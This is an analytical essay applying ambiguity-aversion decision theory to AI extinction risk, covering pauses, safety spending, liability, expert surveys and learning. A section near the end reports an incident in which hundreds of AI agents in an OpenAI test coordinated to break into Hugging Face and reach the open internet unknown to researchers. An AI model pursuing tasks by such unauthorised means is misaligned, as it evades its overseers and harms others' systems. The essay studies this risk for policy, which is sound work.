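| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk so much because, unlike consumption, they do not have diminishing returns. Jones describes them as "in the same units" as extinction risk. If the same number of people are born each year and the planner doesn't discount, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles total welfare, so the planner would accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction in exchange.

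Caring more about future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI leaves mortality unchanged, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if AI halves mortality. The acceptable risk also depends on the value placed on population size. The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* considers an AI that doubles population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year. The acceptable risk is then 52 percent if welfare rises in proportion to population, 36 percent if it rises with the logarithm of population, and 8 percent under an even more cautious formula.

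As in his later paper, Jones counts extinction as no worse than the sum of the individual deaths. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than that should accept less risk.

### Three policies and three accounts of the danger

The second model can show how ambiguity affects the choice between building AI now, delaying it by two years and never building it. Suppose the planner has a risk aversion of 2, and AI would raise growth to 10 percent and halve mortality if it did not cause extinction. She considers three accounts of the danger. In the first, the risk of extinction is 1 percent. In the other two it is 40 percent, but a two-year delay would halve it in only one of them. The table gives expected welfare as a percentage of welfare without AI, with extinction counted as zero.

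| | Risk is 1% | Risk is 40%, delay halves it | Risk is 40%, delay doesn't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 140 | 85 | 85 |
| Build after two years | 138 | 112 | 85 |
| Never build | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Never building AI gives the same welfare under all three accounts, so it removes the disagreement about outcomes. It does the most good under the pessimistic accounts. This meets the sign condition from the climate models, so ambiguity aversion favours never building over building now. Delay narrows the disagreement only if we exclude the account in which delay doesn't help.

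With equal weights on the three accounts, an expected-utility planner would delay, because delay averages 112, compared with 103 for building now and 100 for never building. A maxmin planner would never build. If she dropped the last account, she would also delay, because the worst case for delay would then be 112. In the previous section, a similar doubt about the remedy led her to spend nothing on safety, but here she can choose never to build, which works even if the remedy fails.

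She can prefer never building without being extremely ambiguity-averse. In the smooth ambiguity model with utility measured from extinction, equal weights and constant relative ambiguity aversion ξ, she switches from delay to never building at a ξ of about 6. This number depends on how utility is written, so it isn't directly comparable with the values of ξ from the growth gamble.

Giving up the benefits does not reverse the sign condition in this example. The planner loses 40 points by never building, but only under the optimistic account, where she would be best off anyway and ambiguity aversion gives losses the least weight.

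For safety research, the cost is the same whichever expert is right, so only the reductions in risk matter. Suppose that expert i puts the risk at p_i and expects research to remove a share r_i of it. If H is the more worried of two experts and L the less worried, research narrows the gap between them when

$$p_H\,r_H > p_L\,r_L$$

as long as the two do not change places. If L puts the risk at 5 percent and expects research to remove half of it, L expects a reduction of 2.5 percentage points. If H puts the risk at 50 percent, H only has to believe that research would remove more than a twentieth of it. A pessimist can therefore have serious doubts about safety research and still give an ambiguity-averse planner an additional reason to fund it. Programme B in the second section went the other way because the experts disagreed only about the remedy.

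### Slowing down by a year or two

In July 2026 an open letter called for pacing the frontier of AI development. Dario Amodei took up the idea that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He is the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in how any slowdown works. He argues that companies should use an extra year or two, before models reach critical levels of capability, to work on alignment (making AI systems act as intended). He says this could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

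He proposes three steps: placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, setting common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Companies would keep training models but would spend more time making them safe.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He considers today's models far more informative. On this view, experts' doubts about a delay should depend on its timing, and a late delay is more likely than an early one to reduce the disagreement between their forecasts.

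In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom also finds that a brief late pause is often best, though he starts from different values, counting only the interests of people who already exist. Many of them will die soon without medical advances, so even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting for them. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

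In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published two months after his first essay, Amodei (2026) rejected stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He proposed legislation, including speed limits on AI systems building their own successors. He also argued that the right choices by developers and governments can make the risks very small.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He agrees that careless developers can make the risks much worse, but he thinks that even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a year or two of such practices might leave most of the danger in place. But the extra time might still help a little, and by the inequality above, ambiguity aversion can favour the delay if a worried expert expects even a modest benefit.

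### Pauses in the growth model

*'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden 2024), a post for the effective altruism community, adds pauses to Jones's first model and lets consumption grow by 2 percent a year while the AI is off. That growth makes AI less attractive, because society no longer has to choose between AI and no growth. In one case with nearly logarithmic utility, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15.

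Houlden then considers a six-month pause for safety work. In this scenario, AI would bring growth of 30 percent a year at a yearly risk of 1 percent, and the pause would lower that risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. According to the post, the pause raises welfare only if risk aversion is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9 percent. The largest gain is 3.27 percent of welfare, and the losses are around 0.4 percent.

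These results appear to undervalue pauses. Under the assumptions the post lists (a risk aversion of 2 and a discount rate of 4 percent), a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk to 0.9 percent raises welfare by about 0.2 percent. The planner runs the AI for less than four years with or without the pause, so she loses little from the delay.

The post also lets the planner choose how long to pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. In the original results, a pause was worthwhile only if the risk fell fast and either risk aversion or the discount rate was low. But in August 2025 Houlden reported that the code for this exercise had found local optima instead of global ones. He left the original table in place and linked to new code that finds a pause worthwhile in more cases, so the original table does not show that pauses are rarely worthwhile.

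### When the benefits are ambiguous too

Experts disagree about both how much good AI would do and how dangerous it is. The table below again gives expected welfare as a percentage of welfare without AI, for a planner with a risk aversion of 2. In every case, AI raises growth to 10 percent if humanity survives.

| Risk of extinction | Growth only | Growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 104 | 140 |
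| 19% | 85 | 114 |

Suppose first that the planner knows the risk is 10 percent but doesn't know whether AI would halve mortality. Her expected welfare with AI is 127 if it would and 95 if it wouldn't. If both are equally likely, the average is 111 and an expected-utility planner adopts AI, but a maxmin planner considers only the 95 and refuses. For the maxmin planner, ambiguity about the benefits counts against building AI just as ambiguity about the harm does, because she can avoid both by not building it.

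If the planner is unsure of both the risk and the benefits, the result depends on how the two are correlated. Jones thinks the kind of AI that would transform living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten humanity. In the table, AI would then be either safe and modestly useful (104) or dangerous and very useful (114). Both are better than no AI, so even a maxmin planner would build it. But if a dangerous AI would also be only modestly useful, the possibilities are 85 and 140. The maxmin planner would then refuse to build it because 85 is worse than no AI, even though the average is slightly higher (112 instead of 109).

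Surveying experts only about their probability of catastrophe would miss this difference. To find out what ambiguity aversion implies, a government would also need to know what each expert expects AI to achieve if it goes well.

### Catastrophes on both sides

In the examples so far, everyone agrees about the world without AI. But that world has its own dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics, which AI might reduce. As Houlden notes, a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction from other causes has the same effect in the model as discounting the future by another 1 percent a year. An AI that removed this risk would therefore be valuable for the same reason as one that lengthened lives.

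Removing even a small background extinction risk has a large effect on how much AI risk the planner accepts. With a risk aversion of 2 and no change in mortality, she accepts an AI risk of up to 4.9 percent for 10 percent growth. If a successful AI would also remove a background extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, she accepts up to 9.6 percent. With a background risk of 0.5 percent a year, she accepts up to 25 percent.

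Nobody knows the background risk precisely, so outcomes without AI are ambiguous too, and not building it would not remove the disagreement. If experts disagree more about the dangers AI would remove than about those it would create, ambiguity aversion favours building it.

A country or company that pauses alone also risks letting a less careful developer take the lead. Amodei argues that carefully built AI will be among the best defences against carelessly built AI. The table gives made-up probabilities of catastrophe for a leading developer.

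| | Its own AI is the main danger | A careless rival is the main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 20% | 5% |
| Pause alone | 5% | 30% |

A maxmin planner who considers only the danger from the leader's own AI pauses, because the risk is 5 percent if she pauses and 20 percent if she continues. If she also considers the careless rival, she continues, because the worst-case risk is now 30 percent for pausing and still 20 percent for continuing. She does so even if she thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that the rival is the main danger. An expected-utility planner with that belief would pause, because she would put the risk at 7.5 percent if she pauses and 18.5 percent if she continues.

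The maxmin recommendation therefore depends on which catastrophes are included. It also depends on the exact numbers, because the planner would pause if the 30 percent were 15 percent. Someone who wants a particular answer can usually get it by adding a bad enough scenario to the option they oppose.

A partial slowdown may remove the disagreement. If risk changes linearly between the two rows, the best maxmin policy is five-eighths of the way from pausing to continuing, and both accounts then give a 14.4 percent probability of catastrophe. As in the climate example with normal distributions, the planner chooses the policy at which the models agree.

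Coordination could do better than this. If the rival slowed down too and the risk fell to 5 percent in both columns, the planner would choose a joint slowdown under any of the criteria above. The second and third steps of Amodei's September proposal aim at a joint slowdown. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that slowing down must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

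Joint action looked unlikely when he made the proposal. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of several rival AI companies supported the plan but President Trump rejected a slowdown. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. The United States has since moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is much less than an agreement on the pace of development. The row for pausing alone is still the relevant one for a planner who doubts that rivals will follow.

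### Adopting a new technology slowly

A government can also let developers build a new technology but restrict where people use it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) found in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that slow adoption can be best even for a planner who is neutral towards both risk and ambiguity. In their model, each of many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, each sector that has already switched has a probability η of being unable to switch back, in which case the damage there continues.

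The planner starts with a probability μ that a disaster will ever come. If it is coming, it arrives at rate λ, so every quiet year makes her more optimistic:

$$\dot\mu = -\lambda\,\mu\,(1-\mu)$$

Let Q_O and Q_N be the productivity of the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N their growth rates, and ρ the discount rate. In a given sector, the new technology produces αQ_N and would cause damage of dQ_N after a disaster. The sector should switch when

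$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O \;>\; \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O} + \frac{(d-\alpha)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

The left side is the immediate gain from switching, and the right side is the expected loss from being stuck with the new technology after a disaster. That loss includes the old technology's lost output and the net damage from the new one. If every sector could switch back (η = 0), the right side would be zero, and each sector should switch as soon as the new technology is more productive.

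Suppose the new technology starts out 50 percent more productive, and that after a disaster it does damage worth twice its output. The discount rate is 5 percent, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year, the initial probability of disaster is 20 percent, λ is 10 percent a year and η is one half. The sector should then wait about 7 years before switching if the new technology improves by 3 percent a year, and about 11 years if it improves by 4 percent.

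In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it, so faster growth makes the disaster worse. Faster growth also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so waiting gives up a smaller share of the total. Sectors where misuse would do the least damage should switch first, and adoption should speed up as the planner becomes more confident that no disaster is coming.

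In this model, private companies switch to the new technology too early if they bear only part of the damage it causes. Taxes that differ by sector could correct this. If the government cannot set such taxes, it can still improve outcomes by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

In the model, the planner learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology, which strengthens the case for waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this assumption for simplicity and think it reasonable for misuse that becomes visible without widespread adoption. If people discover the dangers mostly through use, they learn less by waiting. Slow adoption also protects only against harms that depend on how many sectors use the technology, so it would do little about an AI that escapes from the laboratory during training.

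### Extinction is irreversible, and delay usually is not

Those who favour precaution can reply that if society delays AI unnecessarily, it can still build AI later and enjoy most of the benefits, whereas nobody can correct the mistake if AI causes extinction. Being able to build AI later matters for ambiguity aversion because it limits how bad the worst case for delay can be.

Jones's second model gives a rough estimate of the harm from delaying AI. With a risk aversion of 2 and an AI that would halve mortality but carries a 10 percent risk of extinction, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers that risk to just below 9.1 percent. The delay is therefore about as harmful as 0.9 percentage points of extinction risk. This harm includes the deaths during those two years that AI would have prevented, which are also irreversible. If AI would also end a background extinction risk of 0.1 percent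 a year, the harm from the delay rises by about another 0.2 points.

A two-year delay in AI then costs a modest and fairly predictable amount, much as abatement does in the climate models. If the most worried experts also expect the delay to reduce risk the most, their forecasts move closer to everyone else's, and ambiguity aversion strengthens the case for the delay. If they think the delay would achieve nothing, the climate result does not hold for it, and only a longer or permanent restriction reduces the disagreement.

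The reply also fails if delay can cause an irreversible loss. A developer that pauses alone and falls behind a careless rival may never regain the lead, and a war or pandemic that AI would have prevented may happen during the delay. The harm from delay also grows with each additional year, so the argument supports a delay of a year or two better than one of several decades. Supporters of a permanent ban cannot defend it by saying that delay is reversible, because the ban would give up AI's benefits for good.

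## How do the evidence, the choices and the chance to learn differ between climate and AI?

The formulas for ambiguity aversion are the same for AI as for the climate, but a planner who applies them to AI has weaker evidence, faces more all-or-nothing decisions, and gets new information much faster. The weak evidence makes it hard to decide which models to consider. The other two differences can make ambiguity aversion matter more or less, depending on the measure.

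### Measured physics and personal judgment

The 20 distributions in Millner and colleagues' study are differing estimates of one physical quantity, climate sensitivity. The research groups that produced them share a tested theory of how carbon dioxide traps heat, and they can check their results against temperature records. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI would cause a catastrophe, so estimates of the probability of one are mostly personal judgments.

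The latest large survey is by AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. It collected answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and about 10 percent replied. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or a similarly lasting loss of human power was 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a median of 5 percent for the same question in the previous round.

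The table compares the spread of these answers with the spread in a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Its participants, who included AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate forecasts), spent months trying to persuade each other. The quartiles for 2024 come from Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, which describes a survey that appears to be the one by AI Impacts.

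| Group | Event | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or lasting loss of power | 1% | 10% | 25% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Near zero | 0.38% | 1% |

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI. The concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group at about 0.12 percent.

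More recent surveys show no sign of agreement. The technology site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 percent or more, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade was not unreasonable. But he added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

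Forecasts about AI vary partly because the questions differ. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, but a financial loss of 100 billion dollars was enough to count as catastrophic. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that wording strongly affects answers and that participating researchers may be unusually optimistic about what AI can do. In the AI Impacts survey, the middle forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, while the middle forecast for the automation of every occupation was 2098.

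Climate economists also rely on expert judgment when they lack better evidence. Berger and colleagues, for example, took their probabilities of a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation from interviews with a dozen scientists. This is the best reply to the claim that AI is a special case, but those scientists gave a probability for each of several amounts of warming, so Berger and colleagues could calculate whether abatement would bring the experts closer together. If experts give only a single probability of AI catastrophe, no one can calculate whether a policy would narrow their disagreement.

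The closest equivalent for AI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of its expert panel in May and June 2026. The institute asked for the probability that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median expert answered 2 percent if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10 percent if it is rapid. The effect of ambiguity aversion depends on whether the most worried experts see the largest difference in risk between slow and rapid progress, which the two medians do not show.

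A low estimate is also hard to interpret. An expert may say 2 percent because she thinks AI is not very dangerous, or because she expects governments to restrict it in time. The panel's median expert gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would block the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two experts who give the same estimate could therefore disagree sharply about what would happen without such restrictions.

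A single estimate can also hide an expert's own doubts. Suppose every expert puts the risk at 10 percent because each considers two accounts equally likely, one in which the risk is 1 percent and one in which it is 19 percent. If a planner uses only the experts' estimates, which are identical, ambiguity aversion changes nothing. But a planner who uses the two accounts would value the future as if the risk were 17 percent, given logarithmic utility, the usual value of life and an aversion μ of 10.

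### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on these numbers at all. Their argument, in the AI as Normal Technology essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, starts from political legitimacy. A government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and a probability can serve as one only if the forecaster can justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster might do so.

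1. Past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Extinction caused by AI has no similar cases, and animal extinctions or the industrial revolution tell us little about losing control of a superintelligent machine.
2. Theory. Scientists can estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones, because the same physics applies to both. AI risk depends on technology and politics, for which no such model exists.
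3. Judgment. Without cases or a theory, forecasters can only guess. Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers", and point out that few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds.

A forecaster might still earn trust through her record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people cannot tell from a record whether someone exaggerates tiny probabilities. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never answers below 1 percent. They calculate that, with a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first would outscore the second.

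This figure overstates the problem because it assumes the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same questions, luck affects their scores in much the same way, and about 100,000 questions are enough. About 1,000 would be enough if every event had a true probability below 1 percent. The objection about past cases is harder to answer, since someone who predicts ordinary rare events well may have no special skill at predicting an AI catastrophe.

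Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of such estimates, and should instead choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

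A defender of ambiguity aversion can accept most of this argument but reject its conclusion. Economists developed maxmin and similar criteria for decisions in which nobody can justify a single probability, like the vaccine decision that Gilboa and colleagues describe. When estimates are unreliable, there is reason to distrust their average, but not to act as if the danger were zero. One reader commented under the essay that if the forecasts are too poor to support restrictions, they are also too poor to support the authors' claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk.

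Narayanan and Kapoor's advice is close to the unanimity rule in Chambers and Melkonyan's climate example, which allows a change from the status quo only if it is better under every distribution. If the status quo is unrestricted AI development, the rule can reject any costly restriction because of a single account in which the risk is negligible. If the status quo is a world without superintelligent AI, the rule can reject building it because of a single pessimistic account. Narayanan and Kapoor defend their starting point by placing the burden of proof on those who want to limit freedom. That is a political principle, and people who think developers are imposing a risk on everyone else will place the burden on the developers.

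The defence of ambiguity aversion also has a weakness, because the planner still has to decide whose probabilities to consider. The following figures use the two groups that Rosenberg and colleagues brought together, with the same utility, value of life and aversion as before. If the planner gives the groups equal weight, their average estimate of the risk is 10 percent, but she values the future as if it were 18 percent. If she gives the concerned group only a tenth of the weight, she still treats the risk as 14 percent. If she leaves that group out, she treats it as 0.12 percent.

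The planner could reject a study of climate sensitivity whose method fits the temperature record badly, but nobody has a similar test for the concerned and sceptical groups' estimates of AI risk. Ambiguity aversion keeps her from relying on an average that nobody can justify, but it gives the highest estimates even more influence than averaging does, and they may be no better justified.

### A price per tonne and a decision to build

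A climate planner can always cut emissions by one more tonne, so a small ambiguity premium changes her policy a little. Some of the most important decisions about AI do not allow such small changes. For example, a company either publishes a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) or keeps them private. Once others have copied the weights, the company cannot take them back.

Suppose ambiguity aversion makes the planner act as if the risk of extinction were 1.1 times the average estimate. In Jones's model of a one-time choice, a planner with a risk aversion of 2 accepts a risk of up to 4.9 percent in return for 10 percent growth. The premium would stop her from building AI only if the average estimate were between about 4.5 and 4.9 percent. The panel's medians of 2 and 10 percent, which cover a somewhat different event, are both well outside this range.

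Safety spending responds more smoothly because the planner in Jones's model can choose any share of GDP. The table shows how a 10% premium would affect several AI measures, counting all ten years of safety spending.

| Measure | What the planner can adjust | Effect of a 10% premium |
|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | Share of GDP | Rises from 8.3% to 9.3% if the risk is 5% |
| Evaluation | Evaluators' number, time and access | Somewhat more testing |
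| Liability | Charge for a given risk or harm | Charge about a tenth higher |
| Pace | Length of a delay | 11 months longer if each year removes a tenth of the remaining risk |
| Publishing weights | Nothing after publication | Usually none |
| Never building | Nothing | None unless the risk is close to the limit |

The figure for pace assumes that each year of delay costs the same. If each year of delay halved the remaining risk, the premium would lengthen the best delay by less than two months, because most of the benefit would come early.

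Liability is the closest of these measures to a carbon price, because it makes developers pay for harm they would otherwise impose on others. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, and after human extinction nobody would be alive to sue it. To affect the largest risks, a liability rule would have to charge companies before a catastrophe, for instance through compulsory insurance or penalties for near misses.

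AI researchers agree more about funding safety research than about changing the pace of AI development. In the AI Impacts survey, 72 percent wanted more safety research. When asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose a faster one, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one. In the later Cybernews poll, almost 40 percent wanted to slow the most powerful models, and another 15.7 percent wanted a temporary pause.

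AI policy differs less from climate policy than it first appears, because governments and companies can divide many large AI decisions into steps. A company can give a few customers access to a new model before releasing it to the public. In June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models without banning the models. Climate policy also involves choices that can't be divided, such as whether to build a coal plant that will run for 40 years. The climate results offer the least guidance on steps that nobody can divide or reverse.

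The premium for AI may also be much larger than a tenth. When the planner gave the concerned and sceptical groups equal weight, ambiguity aversion raised the probability she acted on from 10 to 18 percent. That increase would reverse any all-or-nothing decision in which the highest acceptable risk is between 10 and 18 percent.

### Learning before an irreversible step

It takes decades to learn from warming how sensitive the climate is, while new AI models can show new capabilities within months. In Jensen and Traeger's climate model, the prospect of learning reduces the effect of ambiguity aversion, because later planners can respond to bad news. By the same reasoning, a government that learns about AI within months could reasonably wait before restricting it.

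Learning helps only if the news is about the danger itself and comes early enough to act on. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, has said that climate change left decades to respond and that AI may not, according to International Business Times. Optimists and pessimists on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel agreed that faster progress increases the risk because society has less time to adapt. Rapid development brings both the evidence and the irreversible step sooner.

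"Waiting" can also mean two opposite policies. A government can wait to regulate while companies keep building, or companies can wait to build while researchers collect evidence. If building the system could cause the catastrophe, only the second policy keeps the choice open.

Jones's model can show when the second kind of waiting is better than building now. Suppose that the extinction risk is either 1 or 40 percent, with equal probability, and that a delay wouldn't change it. As before, successful AI would raise growth to 10 percent and halve mortality, and welfare without AI is 100. Building now gives welfare of 140 if the risk is low and 85 if it is high, an average of 112.5. If the planner waits two years and learns the risk, she builds only if it is low. Welfare is then 138 if the risk is low and 100 if it is high, an average of 119.

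Even if the evidence points to the correct account only 80 percent of the time, waiting is still slightly better than building now, with an average of 113.7. Below about 75 percent, an expected-utility planner would rather build at once. A maxmin planner would build only if the evidence were conclusive, because falsely reassuring evidence would lead her to build the dangerous system.

The accuracy of the evidence matters much more here than how soon it arrives. If it arrives after six months instead of two years, the accuracy required to justify waiting falls only from about 75 to 73 percent. News about what AI can do is therefore a good reason to wait only if it also helps distinguish the dangerous account from the safe one.

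If it does, fast learning is a reason to postpone the irreversible step and to have rules in place before a developer can take it. It is a reason to delay regulation only when governments can introduce a measure soon after new evidence arrives and still prevent the harm. Safety budgets and testing requirements may meet this condition early in development, but a ban on building a system does not if the system already exists.

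Lemoine and Traeger's tipping model illustrates why slowing down does not help by itself. Suppose catastrophe occurs when AI passes some unknown level of capability, and every level up to a maximum is equally likely to be the threshold. The chance of crossing it then depends on how far development goes, not on how many years it takes. A slower pace reduces the risk only if people use the time, for example to raise the threshold through safety research or to find out where it is. In the climate model, the planner notices at once when she has crossed the threshold, but AI developers might not.

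Fast learning can increase the effect of ambiguity aversion. Jensen and Traeger's yearly criterion penalises only the disagreement that the next year's news will resolve. Suppose each year's news closes a constant share K of the gap between the planner's estimate and the truth. If the effects are small and we ignore discounting, the yearly penalties add up to about K times the penalty for the whole disagreement. The total is then about a fiftieth of the full penalty if K is 2 percent, and about half if K is 50 percent. Under this criterion, ambiguity aversion hardly mattered for climate sensitivity, but it could matter for AI if news about AI does resolve the disagreement.

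### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 suggests how much people can learn from such news. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test, and that the researchers running it had not known. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek report on a Bloomberg article, hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) puts their number at 700.

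The break-in showed that AI agents can pursue a task by unauthorised means, that they can do so together, and that their developers may notice too late. Many accounts of how people could lose control of AI include these steps. The break-in did not show that AI can kill large numbers of people. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that making a working virus requires the right sequence, temperature and order of steps, and that one mistake ruins the result. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. But he also says the risk from current models is low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

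A planner can use Bayes' rule to decide how much the incident should change her mind. Suppose again that she gives 10 percent weight to models with a 50 percent risk of AI catastrophe and 90 percent weight to models with a 1 percent risk. If the pessimistic models had predicted an incident like this with a probability of 90 percent and the others with 60 percent, their weight rises to 14 percent and the average risk rises from 5.9 to 8 percent. For a planner with an aversion μ of 10 who faces a 99 percent loss of consumption, the distorted probability rises only from 44 to 45 percent, because she was already planning for the pessimistic models.

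The two predictions in this calculation are invented, and real accounts of AI catastrophe rarely include such numbers. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove. Unless the competing accounts make different predictions about the next few years, the planner can't learn which is right from any incident short of a catastrophe.

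### Who gets to see the evidence

Anyone can check the global temperature record, but much of the evidence about AI belongs to the companies that build it. On 5 November 2026, the research group METR published a report on the pace of development at Anthropic, after four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks there. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the researchers concluded that progress on well-specified tests was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version, and one of its founders said that this evidence could have helped competitors.

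The report gives governments a reason to think they have less time, but it does not show whether the resulting systems would be dangerous. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

Experts' warnings have also changed within weeks. In September, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). By November, when he was on OpenAI's board, he saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very many people or a government would be overthrown. Mother Jones calls the idea of an overthrow so soon an outlier. A planner outside the companies cannot easily tell how much of such a change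 comes from new evidence and how much from the mood among experts. Outside evaluators with better access could help her find out, so evaluation is useful for learning as well as for catching dangerous models.

A smaller disaster might provide clearer evidence. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62 percent chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or do 100 billion dollars of damage in a single event by 2050. The experts gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. Some panel members thought such a disaster would lead governments to act before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. Their lower estimates of that risk depend on the same assumption as Jensen and Traeger's small premium, that later decision-makers will respond to bad news in time.
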